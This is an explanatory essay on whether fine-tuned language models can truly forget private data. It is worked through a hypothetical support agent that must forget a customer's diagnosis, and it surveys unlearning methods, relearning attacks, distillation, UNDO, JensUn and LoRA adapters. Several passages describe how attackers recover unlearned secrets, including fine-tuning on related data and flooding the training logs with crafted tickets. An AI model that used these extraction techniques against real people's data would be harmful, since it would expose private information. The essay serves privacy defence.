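One objection to all these tests is that a customer who chats with the support agent over the internet can't train it. Hu and colleagues name two kinds of attacker who can: someone who has the weights, and someone who can use a service that fine-tunes the model on request. If the company keeps the weights on its own servers and offers no such service, outsiders can only send prompts. Deeb and Roger themselves accept that making information hard to reach, without removing it, may be enough for safety.

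This is a good objection for a model whose weights never change again. The company would still have to worry about theft and forgotten copies, but it could reasonably give more weight to adversarial prompts than to relearning. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Exclusive Unlearning*, where they recommend their method for models that nobody will fine-tune afterwards. The method makes a model forget everything outside a chosen field, such as medicine. It cut the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful answers to almost zero, but the rate rose to about 40% after further training on only 400 examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions.

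The support agent is the opposite case, because once the company restarts the nightly updates, it will train the agent after every deletion, with no attacker involved. If ordinary training can revive a secret, a customer could learn Maria's diagnosis just by asking about her after an update that revived it. Customers also write part of the training data, so someone who wanted the diagnosis could send in many tickets about other people's illnesses, worded like Maria's, and wait for the agent to be trained on them. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the company could filter such tickets if it noticed them.

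Yoon and colleagues point out that a provider that sells fine-tuning can reject training data that mentions a subject the model was made to forget, but can hardly reject data for having familiar sentence patterns.

### Do secrets return in ordinary training?

The reply depends on whether ordinary later training revives secrets, and there is little direct evidence that it does. None of these studies followed a private fact through unlearning and then through weeks of normal updates to a deployed agent, and the results closest to that test conflict.

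In some studies, further training made personal data easier to extract, but nobody had tried to unlearn that data first. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on natural text not designed as an attack can make personal data from earlier training extractable. Zhang and Mireshghallah found that reward training on harmless facts made memorized addresses easier to extract. They also asked their models to list any Enron addresses they knew. Qwen3-8B listed none before the training and 16 real ones after. For a much larger Qwen model, the number rose from 5 to 65. These models had stopped giving the addresses, or had never readily given them, without any edit aimed at the addresses. An edit that targets a secret directly may be harder to reverse.

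When Li, Chen and colleagues used NPO to unlearn email addresses, their attack recovered almost nothing. The attack raised the share of addresses the model could give from 71.0% to 71.3% after mild unlearning, and left it at 32.0% after stronger unlearning. The support company chose NPO, so this is some encouraging evidence, although both models could still give many of the addresses without any attack.

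Random strings also did not return. In an earlier version of their experiment, Li, Chen and colleagues gave invented people addresses made of 12 random characters. The model could recite 95% of these at first, 1% after training on other text, and 2% after the attack. They suspect that the attack works on real addresses because names and addresses follow patterns. By that reasoning, the API key is the least likely of the three secrets to come back. It is less clear how likely the diagnosis is to return. Maria's name gives no clue to her illness, but there are few plausible illnesses, so a faint trace in the weights might be enough to make asthma the model's top guess.

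Studies disagree on whether training an unlearned language model on unrelated text restores the forgotten knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites work by Fan and colleagues in which fine-tuning on unrelated tasks undid unlearning. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), which studied methods related to RMU, found that a few examples from the forget set, or related to it, fully restored the forgotten knowledge, while unrelated examples did not. Rupa and Andy also trained their edited model on background text without the secret. Over 50 steps, the probability of the secret stayed below 0.3% in the edited model and below 1.6% in an untrained control model.

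Fifty steps on a tiny model is far less training than the support agent's 50 million tokens a night. More training gives a hidden secret more chances to resurface, but it also overwrites some of what the model learned earlier. When Rezaei and colleagues trained a model on TOFU's fictional authors and then on ordinary web text, it forgot much of what it knew about those authors without any unlearning. The nightly updates could make Maria's diagnosis harder to recover or bring it back, and the published experiments don't show which is more likely.

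The company can find out for its own agent by testing the updates on a copy of the edited agent. It still has about two weeks of old logs. After removing anything about Maria's health, it can train the copy on them night by night, in order, and measure the probability of asthma for Maria and for the control employees after each night. This test may be somewhat harsher than real use, because the agent has seen these logs before, and in Siddiqui and colleagues' classifiers, familiar data revived more of what had been unlearned than fresh data did. The test should also include a few runs at higher learning rates, since Deeb and Roger found that the learning rate can determine the result.

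If the probability of the diagnosis stays low in the rehearsal, the company can restart the nightly updates and keep testing. Every night, it can measure the probability of each of the twenty illnesses for Maria and compare it with the average for the control employees, so it doesn't need to keep a record of her actual illness. If any of these probabilities starts to rise for Maria alone, the company should stop the updates and investigate.

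## Whether deployment secrets come out more easily than pretrained knowledge

The most discouraging result so far, a recovery rate of at least 88%, is for facts that a model learned in pretraining. The agent learned Maria's diagnosis much later, in one night of fine-tuning. If knowledge learned later is easier to remove, the company has a better chance of removing the diagnosis than that figure suggests.

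### Random birthdays

Deeb and Roger tested unlearning by training the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and asking it about the rest. For one set of facts learned after pretraining, they invented names, gave each a random birth year, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on them. After unlearning with gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. The original model presumably knew nearly all the birth years, so accuracy was also below about 35%. A model that had never seen the birth years reached 31.2% at best, so very little can have been recovered. After unlearning with RMU, the recovery rate was still high.

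Deeb and Roger treat the low rates as a warning that benchmarks built on fine-tuned facts can overstate how well unlearning works. The same result is encouraging for a developer whose model did learn its secret after pretraining. Deeb and Roger did not test the support company's method, NPO with a retain term, but it is closer to gradient difference than to RMU.

The result also depended on whether the names in the data were unique. In an earlier version of the experiment, a few names had accidentally appeared more than once with different birth years, and the attack recovered the birthdays. After Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates with unique names, the attack could no longer recover most of the information. They don't explain why a few repeated names made such a difference. Real support logs may be more like the earlier version, because they contain people who share a name and records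 that contradict each other.

### What forgetting costs the model

Two studies of models that handle images as well as text found that knowledge learned after pretraining is easier to unlearn. Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025), in *PULSE*, fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on 100 invented people and made it forget 50 of them. Separately, they made the original model forget 20 celebrities it already knew well. Forgetting the invented people lowered the model's score on a general test of image understanding by at most about 10%, while forgetting the smaller group of celebrities lowered it by more than 90%.

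Some of this gap may come from the set-up. Kawakami and colleagues mention using an adapter only for the invented people. If they changed all the weights for the celebrities, that could have done more damage. The 10% figure may also be too optimistic for an agent that handles only text. In another comparison, apparently on the invented people, gradient ascent lowered the general score from 75.1 to 71.1 when it could change both the language model and the part that connects images to language, but to 48.8 when it could change only the language model. The 48.8 is more relevant to the support agent, which has no image connection.

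Unlearning also largely preserved the model's general ability only when it was done in a single edit. When Kawakami and colleagues split the 50 invented people into five batches and unlearned one batch at a time, the model lost almost all its general ability.

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared more closely matched knowledge, setting real faces against invented people and real landmarks against invented ones. With NPO at the same settings, accuracy on the invented subjects collapsed during the first pass through the forget set, while accuracy on the real ones fell much more slowly. The gap was smaller when averaged over eight methods, partly because some methods barely worked and others severely damaged the model.

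Both studies measured how much the models forgot and how much their other abilities declined. Neither tested whether further training could bring the knowledge back, so a fast drop in accuracy could mean that facts learned late in training are easy to remove, or only that they are easy to suppress.

### Reversing a recent update

Chew and colleagues offer two related explanations. An invented landmark has few connections to anything else the model knows, whereas the model learned about a real one along with its city, its history and much else. Most unlearning methods also work like fine-tuning in reverse, so when a model learned a fact late, they may be able to undo the update that taught it.

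They express this as a mathematical result. Let θ₀ be the model as it was after pretraining. If it learned the fact later, returning to θ₀ removes the fact and costs nothing that θ₀ knew. If it learned the fact in pretraining, θ₀ contains the fact, so the weights have to move somewhere new. Suppose the model's score on the fact must fall by γ, and moving the weights by one unit can change that score by at most K. The weights then have to move a distance of at least d = γ/K, and the model's score on other knowledge falls by at least

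μd²/2 − ε₀d,

where μ measures how quickly other knowledge suffers as the weights move, and ε₀ limits how much a small move could improve it. The loss is certain if d is large enough for the first term to outweigh the second.

This is weaker support than it may appear. The result assumes that other knowledge suffers when the weights move, which is much of what it is meant to explain, and Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong. For a late fact, the solution the proof treats as harmless to other knowledge is the clean checkpoint, θ₀, which the support company has overwritten. The proof doesn't show that NPO would return to it from the day-40 weights. Returning to θ₀ would also erase everything useful the agent had learned since, a loss the proof leaves out.

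### Late facts that stayed in the weights

Deeb and Roger also deliberately hid facts a model had learned late. They fine-tuned only the first half of the model's layers on random birthdays, until its accuracy reached 98%. They then froze those layers and used gradient difference on the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays while keeping others. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forgotten birthdays and was 82% on the others. The information was still in the first half, which had not changed. Training on some of the forgotten birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the rest of them to 83%.

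This edit resembles the one the company needs, because the agent must forget Maria's illness while remembering similar facts about her colleagues. No company would restrict an edit to the second half of the layers to hide a secret, but ordinary unlearning may also change mainly the later layers. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's activations before and after it unlearned fine-tuned facts, and concluded that unlearning leaves the deeper encoding of the knowledge largely intact. The activations stayed very similar through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only in the later ones. This evidence is indirect, because the model might have stored the facts in the later layers, which did change.

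Models also learn about TOFU's invented authors after pretraining, and testers have often recovered those facts. Adversarial prompts in the Massachusetts–Microsoft study recovered some answers word for word, and Yoon and colleagues restored authors' names by training on similar sentences. When unlearning had changed all the weights, Yoon and colleagues recovered the forgotten facts faster by training a small adapter than by training the whole model, so an attacker would need little computing power.

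*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) includes a similar test with a better control. After unlearning, the researchers trained each model on a random tenth of the forget set and measured the shortest prefix that made it complete a forgotten answer. With several unlearning methods, this training made the answers easier to extract again, while they stayed hard to extract from a model originally trained only on the retain set. NPO left the least to recover, consistent with the low recovery that Li, Chen and colleagues found after NPO. The unlearning method therefore seems to matter at least as much as when the model learned the fact.

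### Repeated secrets and crowded tickets

A celebrity appears in thousands of pretraining documents, alongside many other facts, while an invented person introduced in later training may appear in a few short sentences. Several experiments suggest that repetition and connections to other facts partly explain why pretrained facts and later ones differ in how easily they can be removed.

*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 10,000 invented people, some of whom appeared ten times as often as others. It then used unlearning to remove the answers to questions such as where someone worked. In the smallest model, accuracy on these questions fell below 20% for both groups. But given the beginning of a biography, the model was still about 20 percentage points better at completing the detail for the people it had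 seen more often. Larger models also lost the answers to the questions, but they could still complete more of the biographies. When the unlearning method was training on "I don't know" as the answer, accuracy at completing biographies never fell below 98%.

Krishnan and colleagues found the same pattern when they made a 7-billion-parameter model forget capital cities. The model forgot rarely mentioned capitals faster and more completely. In Hu, Fu and colleagues' experiment with pairs of names, repetition also made further training more likely to recover a forgotten pair.

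A fact learned late can also be hard to separate from the facts around it. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on 862 facts about 100 invented people and tried to make them forget 100 of the facts. Forgetting was much harder when the same training passage contained both facts to forget and facts to keep. Support tickets usually contain both. Maria's ticket might include her illness, her job and the software fault she was reporting, and the agent needs to keep the last two.

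Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri also found that facts were easier to unlearn if the model had learned them from several paraphrases. But paraphrasing made the facts easier to extract before unlearning, so this isn't a reason to paraphrase secrets. In an 8-billion-parameter model, paraphrasing raised the average probability of the right answer under a new wording from 0.44 to 0.64.

Results from other kinds of model are consistent with this. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) found that images were harder to remove from image classifiers when their internal representations overlapped with those of the retained images. *Scrub It Out!* (2025) tested unlearning on secrets that a code-writing model had learned in its main training. It reports better results for secret keys than for email or IP addresses, and suggests this is because keys are unusual strings with few duplicates.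 A secret from early training may therefore be fairly easy to remove if it is rare and unconnected to anything else.

By this reasoning, the API key should be the easiest of the three secrets to remove, provided it appeared in only one ticket. The merger is probably the hardest, since dozens of logs contain clues to it and many of those logs also contain facts the agent should keep. Maria's diagnosis is somewhere in between.

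### Thirty nights between learning and unlearning

Most benchmarks train a model on some facts and have it unlearn them immediately. The support agent trained for another thirty nights after it learned the diagnosis, which could have made the diagnosis easier or harder to remove.

Yu, He and colleagues varied the order of training in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025). They fine-tuned five models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, in four stages: following instructions, TOFU, maths, and refusing unsafe requests. The refusal stage came first, second, third or last. They then made the models unlearn the refusals with gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO, without a retain set.

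In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was slowest when it came straight after the refusal stage. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model unlearned with NPO, for example, the average log probability of a refusal fell by 0.7 when unlearning came straight after the refusal stage, and by 2.2 to 3.4 when other training came between them. It fell most with one stage in between and less with two or three, so adding more stages did not steadily make unlearning faster.

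This is mildly good news for the company, because the agent did not learn its secret recently. However, the models were forgetting a habit they had learned from about 4,500 examples, and a single diagnosis may behave differently. The experiment also measured how fast the refusals became unlikely, not whether further training could restore them. In a smaller experiment, Yu, He and colleagues taught a model two wordings of the same kind of answer, then made it unlearn one. The other wording also became unlikely in two of the six training orders.

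A practice run on a newly invented employee may therefore be a poor guide to unlearning facts about Maria. If fresh facts are slower to unlearn, the number of steps that works for the invented employee could be too many for Maria. The company should keep deciding when to stop based on the agent's answers about her.

Theory gives some reason to expect a secret's influence to fade. Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, analyse a model that learns tasks one after another, with a penalty for moving far from its previous weights. At each step, it minimises

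average loss on the new data + (λ/2)‖w − w_previous‖²,

where w is the new weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Consider two copies of the agent that differ only in whether they saw Maria's ticket, and then train on the same logs. If the loss curves upwards by at least μ in every direction, each night multiplies the distance between the copies by at most λ/(μ + λ). At 0.9 a night, about 4% of the original difference would remain after thirty nights.

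A language model's loss doesn't curve upwards in every direction, so μ can be negative. The factor is then greater than one, and the formula no longer guarantees fading. Even a 4% difference could reveal the diagnosis to someone who can read the weights precisely. Hu, Duan and Zhang therefore add random noise to hide what remains, and recent data needs more noise.

Other evidence also suggests that a model may retain an old secret. The attack that Li, Chen and colleagues ran on faded email addresses raised the share recovered by 6 to 21 percentage points across all six models they tested. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* recommends that privacy tests cover a model's whole training history, not only the latest stage.

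The closest experiment on unlearning itself is Rezaei and colleagues' test of forget vectors after further training on web text, but that training was less than half of what the support agent gets in one night. None of these experiments unlearned private facts after different delays and then tried to recover them.

### An experiment that could settle it

Comparing celebrities with invented people can't separate the effect of timing from the effects of fame and repetition. Wei and colleagues' Hubble models could, because they include pairs that differ only in whether pretraining included invented biographies and other planted texts. A researcher could fine-tune the model pretrained without the biographies until it reproduced them about as accurately as the other model, then unlearn the same details from both and try to recover them. The biographies even include random identifiers, which are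 a good substitute for an API key.

The effect of delay needs a second experiment, which the support company could run on an open model of the same size, using forty nights of its logs:

1. Invent 1,200 employees and give each an illness drawn at random from a list of twenty. Invent another 100 who never appear in training.
2. Divide the 1,200 at random into twelve groups of 100. The groups differ in whether their tickets enter the logs on night 10, 25 or 40, whether one ticket or sixteen state the illness, and whether those tickets also contain facts the agent should keep.
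3. After night 40, make two copies of the model. Unlearn all 1,200 illnesses in one copy and leave the other alone.
4. Train both copies on the true illnesses of half of each group. Then ask about the other half, and about the 100 employees who never appeared.

The copy that skipped unlearning shows how many illnesses in each group were forgotten without it. Suppose that copy gets 30 of 50 illnesses right for a group from night 10, and 45 of 50 for the matching group from night 40. If the unlearned copy gets 24 and 9 right, further training has recovered about 80% of the older secrets that the first copy retained and 20% of the fresh ones, ignoring a few lucky guesses. Benchmarks that unlearn immediately would then be far too optimistic about Maria's diagnosis. If both rates were low, the random-birthdays result would be much more relevant to her.

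Training would take little compute, so most of the work would be preparing the tickets. With 50 test questions per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more, and the company would have to repeat it with new names to find smaller ones. The company could also test more levels of repetition. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on sensitive data at six frequencies and measured how much testers could extract. At least one run should unlearn a single group, in case unlearning 1,200 illnesses together teaches the model to withhold illnesses in general.

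## Stronger removal methods and what they cost

Suppose the edited agent fails its relearning test: after the company trains it on other people's illnesses, it again says that Maria has asthma. Without a clean checkpoint, the company needs an edit that survives further training. Researchers have proposed several methods, which take anywhere from about an hour of computing to a repeat of pretraining.

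### Earlier methods that failed under wider attacks

Whether an edit seems to survive depends on how hard the tester tries to undo it. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) searches for weights where small changes hardly affect the model's outputs, so a little fine-tuning shouldn't bring the secret back. RepNoise adds noise to the activations for forgotten material. TAR trains the model to withstand simulated attacks.

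SAM, RepNoise and TAR all weakened when tested against more attacks. Lee, Foote and colleagues (*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, 2025) found that SAM and RepNoise lost much of their protection when the attack grew from 40 training steps to 500. RepNoise resisted some attacks well but did much worse if the attacker shrank the weights slightly before training. Lee and colleagues also note that TAR's designers found a few attacks that fully restored the forgotten material. Siddiqui and colleagues found that TAR added no resistance in image classifiers. Singh, Müller and colleagues (*Unlearning That Lasts*, 2025) combined SAM with NPO and reduced accuracy on forgotten questions to 15%, but further training raised it to 58%. They tried only a few settings, so better ones may exist.

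The newer methods below deserve the same caution, because each result comes from the team that designed the method.

### Distillation into a blank model

Lee and colleagues first tested what training a model to match a reference model's outputs can achieve. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a reference model of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference until the two gave almost identical outputs in both languages. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean nearly perfectly. But when they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster.

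A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same reference, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference did. The two imitators differed only in their starting weights, so the bilingual model's head start must have come from Korean still in its weights.

This suggests a way to remove information:

1. Unlearn the secret with a standard method. The edited model becomes the teacher.
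2. Create a student with the same design and random weights.
3. Run both on a large body of text, and train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token.
4. Delete the teacher and keep the student.

In the third step, the student minimises

D = Σ p_teacher(v) · log( p_teacher(v) / p_student(v) ),

where the sum covers every possible next token v. The student never receives the teacher's weights. By the data-processing inequality, it can therefore hold no more information about the diagnosis than the text and the teacher's probabilities on it reveal. If the edited agent gives asthma 5% for Maria and 5% for everyone else, the student has nothing to copy, even if the teacher's weights still link Maria to asthma. If the agent gives asthma 9% for Maria, the student can learn that difference, because it copies all the probabilities and not just the top answer.

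Distillation therefore depends on the quality of the first edit. In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues made a 300-million-parameter model forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. One teacher, unlearned by making its answers as uncertain as possible, got 80% of the retained problems right and 1.3% of the forgotten ones. Another, unlearned with RMU, got 62% of the retained problems right and 6.8% of the forgotten ones, and its student relearned the forgotten operations more easily than the first teacher's student did.

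The attacks were fairly thorough. Lee and colleagues trained each model on the forgotten material for 500 steps (about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million of arithmetic), tried ten learning rates, and used the attacker's best result at each point. They compared the results with a control model trained from scratch without the forgotten material. Models that had only been through unlearning recovered quickly, while the distilled ones took much longer, in some cases about as long as the control. Comparing against this control also addresses Deeb and Roger's objection that nobody knows how many relearning steps would show that information is gone.

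These experiments removed a language and two kinds of arithmetic, not private facts. Half of the first model's training data was in Korean, while Maria's diagnosis may have appeared in only one ticket. The argument about what a student can copy also applies to private facts, but the measured results may not.

### Damaging the weights part of the way

In these experiments, the student needed as many training steps as the original model's pretraining. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues start the student from a damaged copy of the teacher. They call the method UNDO, and the student's starting weights are

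θ_start = (1 − α) · θ_teacher + α · β · N,

where N is a set of random weights, α sets how much of the teacher to replace, and β scales the noise. With α at 0 the student is the teacher, and with α and β both at 1 it is blank. Training then continues until the student regains 95% of the teacher's performance on what it should keep.

Damaging the model more made it more resistant to relearning, but the repair took longer. At α = 0.6, the repair used about 35% as much text as pretraining in the language experiment and 20% as much in the arithmetic one. For knowledge acquired in pretraining, a model treated with UNDO at its strongest setting resisted relearning as well as one retrained without the forgotten data, and it took 60 to 80% of the compute. UNDO also needs labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas retraining requires the developer to find everything that should be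 left out.

The partial version lacks the theoretical guarantee, though, because the student starts with weights derived from the teacher's. In some runs Lee and colleagues set β to zero, which only shrinks every weight by the same factor. Anyone who knew the factor could reverse that exactly, so any removal in those runs must come from the training that follows. The only evidence for UNDO is therefore that the attacks tried so far have failed.

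It worked less well on a real pretrained model, Google's open Gemma-2-2B, from which Lee and colleagues tried to remove hazardous knowledge. They used α = 0.25 and 300 million tokens, 0.015% as many as in Gemma's pretraining, and the process took about seven hours on one GPU. The knowledge came back more slowly than after unlearning alone, but accuracy on a broad exam fell from 55% to 49%. With α at 0.6, it fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing. Other methods designed to resist relearning had a similar tradeoff between forgetting and ability.

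Lee and colleagues blame the small amount of repair training and expect developers with the full pretraining data to do better. A company that builds its agent on someone else's open model usually has neither that data nor the compute to use it.

### Moving the weights far from where they started

In Siddiqui and colleagues' airplane experiments, the edits that failed had moved the weights only a short distance. One way to understand this is to mix the original and edited weights,

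θ(t) = (1 − t) · θ_original + t · θ_edited,

and test the model at each value of t between 0 and 1. With a fragile edit, accuracy stayed high all the way along. Nothing then stops ordinary training from drifting back towards the original weights, which also fit the retained data well. Between the original model and one retrained from scratch, accuracy collapsed part of the way.

Siddiqui and colleagues used this to design three methods:

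- Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then trains the model on the retain set to repair the damage. In a network with 11 million weights, the noise moves the model a distance of about 0.02 × √11,000,000, or 66.
- Weight Dist Reg trains on the retain set and rewards the model for moving away from its original weights.
- CBFT makes the model perform badly at the midpoint between the old and new weights.

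The attacker trained for ten passes through the retain set, with 0, 10 or 100 of the 500 forgotten pictures added. The control was again a retrained classifier. The first two methods resisted the attack much better than older ones. CBFT, which put a barrier between the old and new weights but did not move the model very far, was less resistant than those two. Distance from the old weights therefore predicted resistance better than the presence of a barrier did.

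Resistance lowered accuracy, and the most resistant models did worst on new pictures. Siddiqui and colleagues tested only image classifiers, which they could repair by training on nearly all the original data. The Gemma results suggest that a language model would be much harder to repair.

Moving the weights a long way also doesn't prove that a secret has been removed. Reordering a network's internal units, along with their connections, would change the weights greatly, but the model would still give exactly the same answers, including any secrets. Which parts of the model change seems to matter too. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports that relearning easily reverses changes to the dominant components of a language model's activations, and that changes to the minor components last longer. A method that targets the minor components reduced recovery of hazardous knowledge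 and of the years of historical events.

### JensUn and paraphrased forget sets

Singh and colleagues' method, JensUn, trains the model to answer "No idea". Ordinary refusal training does much the same, but JensUn measures the error differently, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P, M) + ½ · KL(Q, M), where M = (P + Q)/2.

Here P and Q are two sets of next-token probabilities, and KL is the measure D from the distillation formula. The JSD can't exceed log 2, so training can't push the loss up or down without limit. JensUn also uses the JSD on the retain set, to keep the model's probabilities close to the original model's.

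The two losses differ most at the start of training. If the model gives the refusal token probability q, the usual loss pushes with strength 2(1 − q) and JensUn with strength q(1 − q) · log((1 + q)/q). At q = 0.001, these are about 2 and 0.007. The usual loss therefore changes the model sharply before the retain term has anything to correct. JensUn's smaller early changes let the developer continue unlearning for longer without ruining the model.

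Singh and colleagues tested JensUn on facts from pretraining, which should be harder to remove than a recent secret. They used it to make a 3-billion-parameter Llama model forget the answers to 100 questions about five fairly obscure events, such as the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland. They counted a fact as remembered if the model correctly answered any of 15 rewordings of the question. By that strict standard, accuracy fell from 76% to zero, while accuracy on related questions fell only from 60% to 56%.

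They then trained the unlearned models for 600 steps on either general-knowledge questions or the retain set. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten questions for models that had 400 steps of unlearning.

| Method | Before further training | After general-knowledge questions | After the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| Refusals with the usual loss | 2% | 43% | 51% |
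| RMU | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The length of unlearning mattered a great deal. After only 200 steps of JensUn, training on the retain set brought accuracy back to 23%.

In a harder test, similar to Deeb and Roger's, the attacker trained the model on the true answers for two of the five events, and Singh and colleagues asked it about the other three. The model got 5% right after 200 steps, 13% after 600 and 15% after 1,000. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate was at least 88%. They used different facts and models, but the gap is large enough to be encouraging. Rounding the weights to 4 bits recovered nothing.

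Singh and colleagues had no control model that had never learned the facts, so some of the 15% may be guesses. They used only one learning rate for the tests in the table. They also scored only what the model said. As with other refusal training, the true answer could still be the second most likely response, behind "No idea".

All four methods in the table trained on five paraphrases of each question, yet about half of the forgotten facts came back with two of them. Paraphrasing was thus less reliable here than for Yoon and colleagues, whose paraphrased forget set kept authors' names from coming back. They had GPT-4o reword the questions and kept the versions least like the originals. This cut the similarity between the forget set and the attacker's questions from 0.45 to 0.22, on a scale where 1 means identical text.

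Paraphrasing probably helps more with uniform questions like TOFU's than with varied material. The company should still do it because it takes little effort, but it won't make a fragile method robust.

### Changing the update rule

The company could also keep NPO and change how each training step adjusts the weights. AdamW scales the change to each weight separately. *Spectral Unlearning* (November 2026) treats each layer's weights as a matrix and adjusts them together. It splits the matrix of gradients into independent patterns,

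G = U Σ Vᵀ,

where Σ holds the strength of each pattern, and then changes the weights by −η · U Vᵀ, where η is the learning rate. Leaving out Σ gives every pattern the same strength. If two patterns have strengths of 10 and 0.1, plain gradient descent moves the weights 100 times as far along the first, while a spectral update moves them equally far along both. The exact calculation is too slow for a large model, so the paper uses three approximations.

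In the paper's relearning test, which used 40 of 400 forgotten TOFU questions, the spectral versions of gradient difference, NPO and RMU had all recovered less forgotten knowledge by the end than the ordinary versions. Spectral NPO stayed close to the retrained reference model, which went through the same attack.

That is a good control, and better than JensUn's. But the attacker had only forty questions, far less text than Lee and colleagues' 8 million tokens, and the TOFU models had 1 and 3 billion parameters. Before the attack, the two versions of NPO were almost indistinguishable, so a developer who skipped the relearning test would have seen little reason to switch from AdamW. On the larger model, the combined score for forgetting, privacy and usefulness was 0.72 with AdamW and 0.73 with the best spectral version, against 0.74 for the reference.

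Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, find directions in the model's activations that the forgotten material uses and the retained material doesn't, then insert a step that sets the activations along those directions to zero. The method trains only about 100,000 parameters. After five passes of training on similar material, accuracy on a forgotten biology topic was 38%, compared with at least 51% for rival methods. But the original weights remain unchanged, so someone who steals them can delete the extra step and get the old model back.

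### The bill for the support agent

These costs are different for a secret that is thirty nights old. The table assumes that the agent's pretraining used 4 trillion tokens, like OLMo-2-7B's, and that the company uses the same GPU as in the rollback calculation. In distillation, the teacher also has to process every token, so each token takes eight operations per parameter instead of six. The JensUn figure is scaled up from the 15 minutes on two GPUs that Singh and colleagues reported.

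| Method | Time on one GPU | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining thirty nights | 50 hours | The clean checkpoint and the logs |
| JensUn | About 1 hour | The secret and similar data to keep |
| UNDO with α = 0.25 | 13 hours | 300 million tokens of general text |
| UNDO with α = 0.6 | 4 to 7 years | 20 to 35% of the pretraining text |
| Distillation into a blank model | 20 years | All the pretraining text |

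Distilling into a blank model takes as much compute as almost 300 years of nightly training. Even the mildest version of UNDO takes as much as eight nights, so if the company had noticed the secrets within a week, retraining would have taken less compute and been more reliable. JensUn and spectral NPO take less compute than a rollback, but the company then has to attack copies of the unlearned model at several learning rates. Even if those attacks recover nothing, the company has less assurance than it would from retraining on logs that don't depend on the diagnosis.

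The company has overwritten its clean checkpoint, but if the agent began as a public model, the company can download that model again. Its weights have never been trained on Maria's ticket. Fine-tuning it on the remaining two weeks of logs would take 23 GPU-hours, but the new agent would lack whatever the old one learned before those two weeks.

Distilling the edited agent into the public model on the same logs would take about 31 hours and might preserve more of that earlier learning. The company would first have to remove every conversation that involves Maria or hints at the merger, so that the edited agent's answers reveal as little as possible. Lee and colleagues did not test a student that starts from a public model, but their comparison of the two imitators suggests that this would work. The student's starting weights would contain no trace of the diagnosis, so it could learn the diagnosis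 only if the logs or the edited agent's answers still revealed it.

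## Keeping what an agent learns in adapters that can be deleted

Most of the company's repairs have been slow or uncertain because nightly training mixed the secrets into weights that also hold everything else the agent knows. In its next agent, the company can freeze the base weights and put new learning into adapters. Deleting an adapter can remove a secret exactly, but only if nothing else learned from that adapter. The deletion also removes anything useful the adapter had learned.

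### How a LoRA adapter works

Most of a language model's weights are in large tables of numbers, called matrices. To process text, the model multiplies each matrix W by a list of numbers x. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving W frozen and training a small correction beside it, so that the output is

h = Wx + BAx.

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer chooses the rank r, which is usually small. B starts at zero, so an adapter has no effect before training. Training adjusts only A and B.

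A 4096 × 4096 matrix contains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B and A together contain

4096 × 16 + 16 × 4096 = 131,072,

which is 1/128 as many. If the company adapts four such matrices in each of 32 layers, the whole adapter has about 17 million parameters and takes up 34 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the agent.

Dropping BA leaves h = Wx, the original model. The company doesn't have to estimate what Maria's ticket did to W, because training never changed W. A different diagnosis would have changed A and B but not W, so by Deeb and Roger's definition W contains no information about the diagnosis.

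Developers often merge an adapter into the base weights by storing W + BA as a single matrix, which makes the model slightly faster to run. Hu, Shen and colleagues point out that subtracting BA recovers W, but on a computer the result can be slightly off because of rounding. With three significant digits, 0.998 + 0.00456 rounds to 1.00, and subtracting 0.00456 then gives 0.995 instead of 0.998. These errors depend on the adapter, so they could in principle carry a little information about the secret. It is safer to reload W from the original file and delete the merged copy.

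### When deletion is exact

Deleting an adapter removes everything it learned only if:

- nobody merged it into base weights that are still in use
- no other adapter trained while it was attached
- nobody used its outputs, or the logs it trained on, to train anything else.

An attached adapter changes the model's predictions, and every training update depends on those predictions. If the company trains the week 3 adapter with the week 2 adapter attached, the new adapter's weights depend partly on Maria's ticket, even if no week 3 log mentions her.

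Training decisions based on the data can also make unlearning inexact. Suppose the company groups customers with similar tickets and trains one adapter per group. Without Maria's ticket, the groups might have been different. *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (Kuo, Setlur and colleagues, 2025) therefore forms any groups at random, since otherwise a deletion could mean regrouping and retraining everything.

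The company also has to find every copy of the adapter, and a 34-megabyte file is easy to copy. But the company will always have a control for its tests, because the frozen base model was never trained on any of the logs. It can compare any adapter with that model, which was impossible for the agent whose clean checkpoint it had overwritten.

### By user, by client or by week

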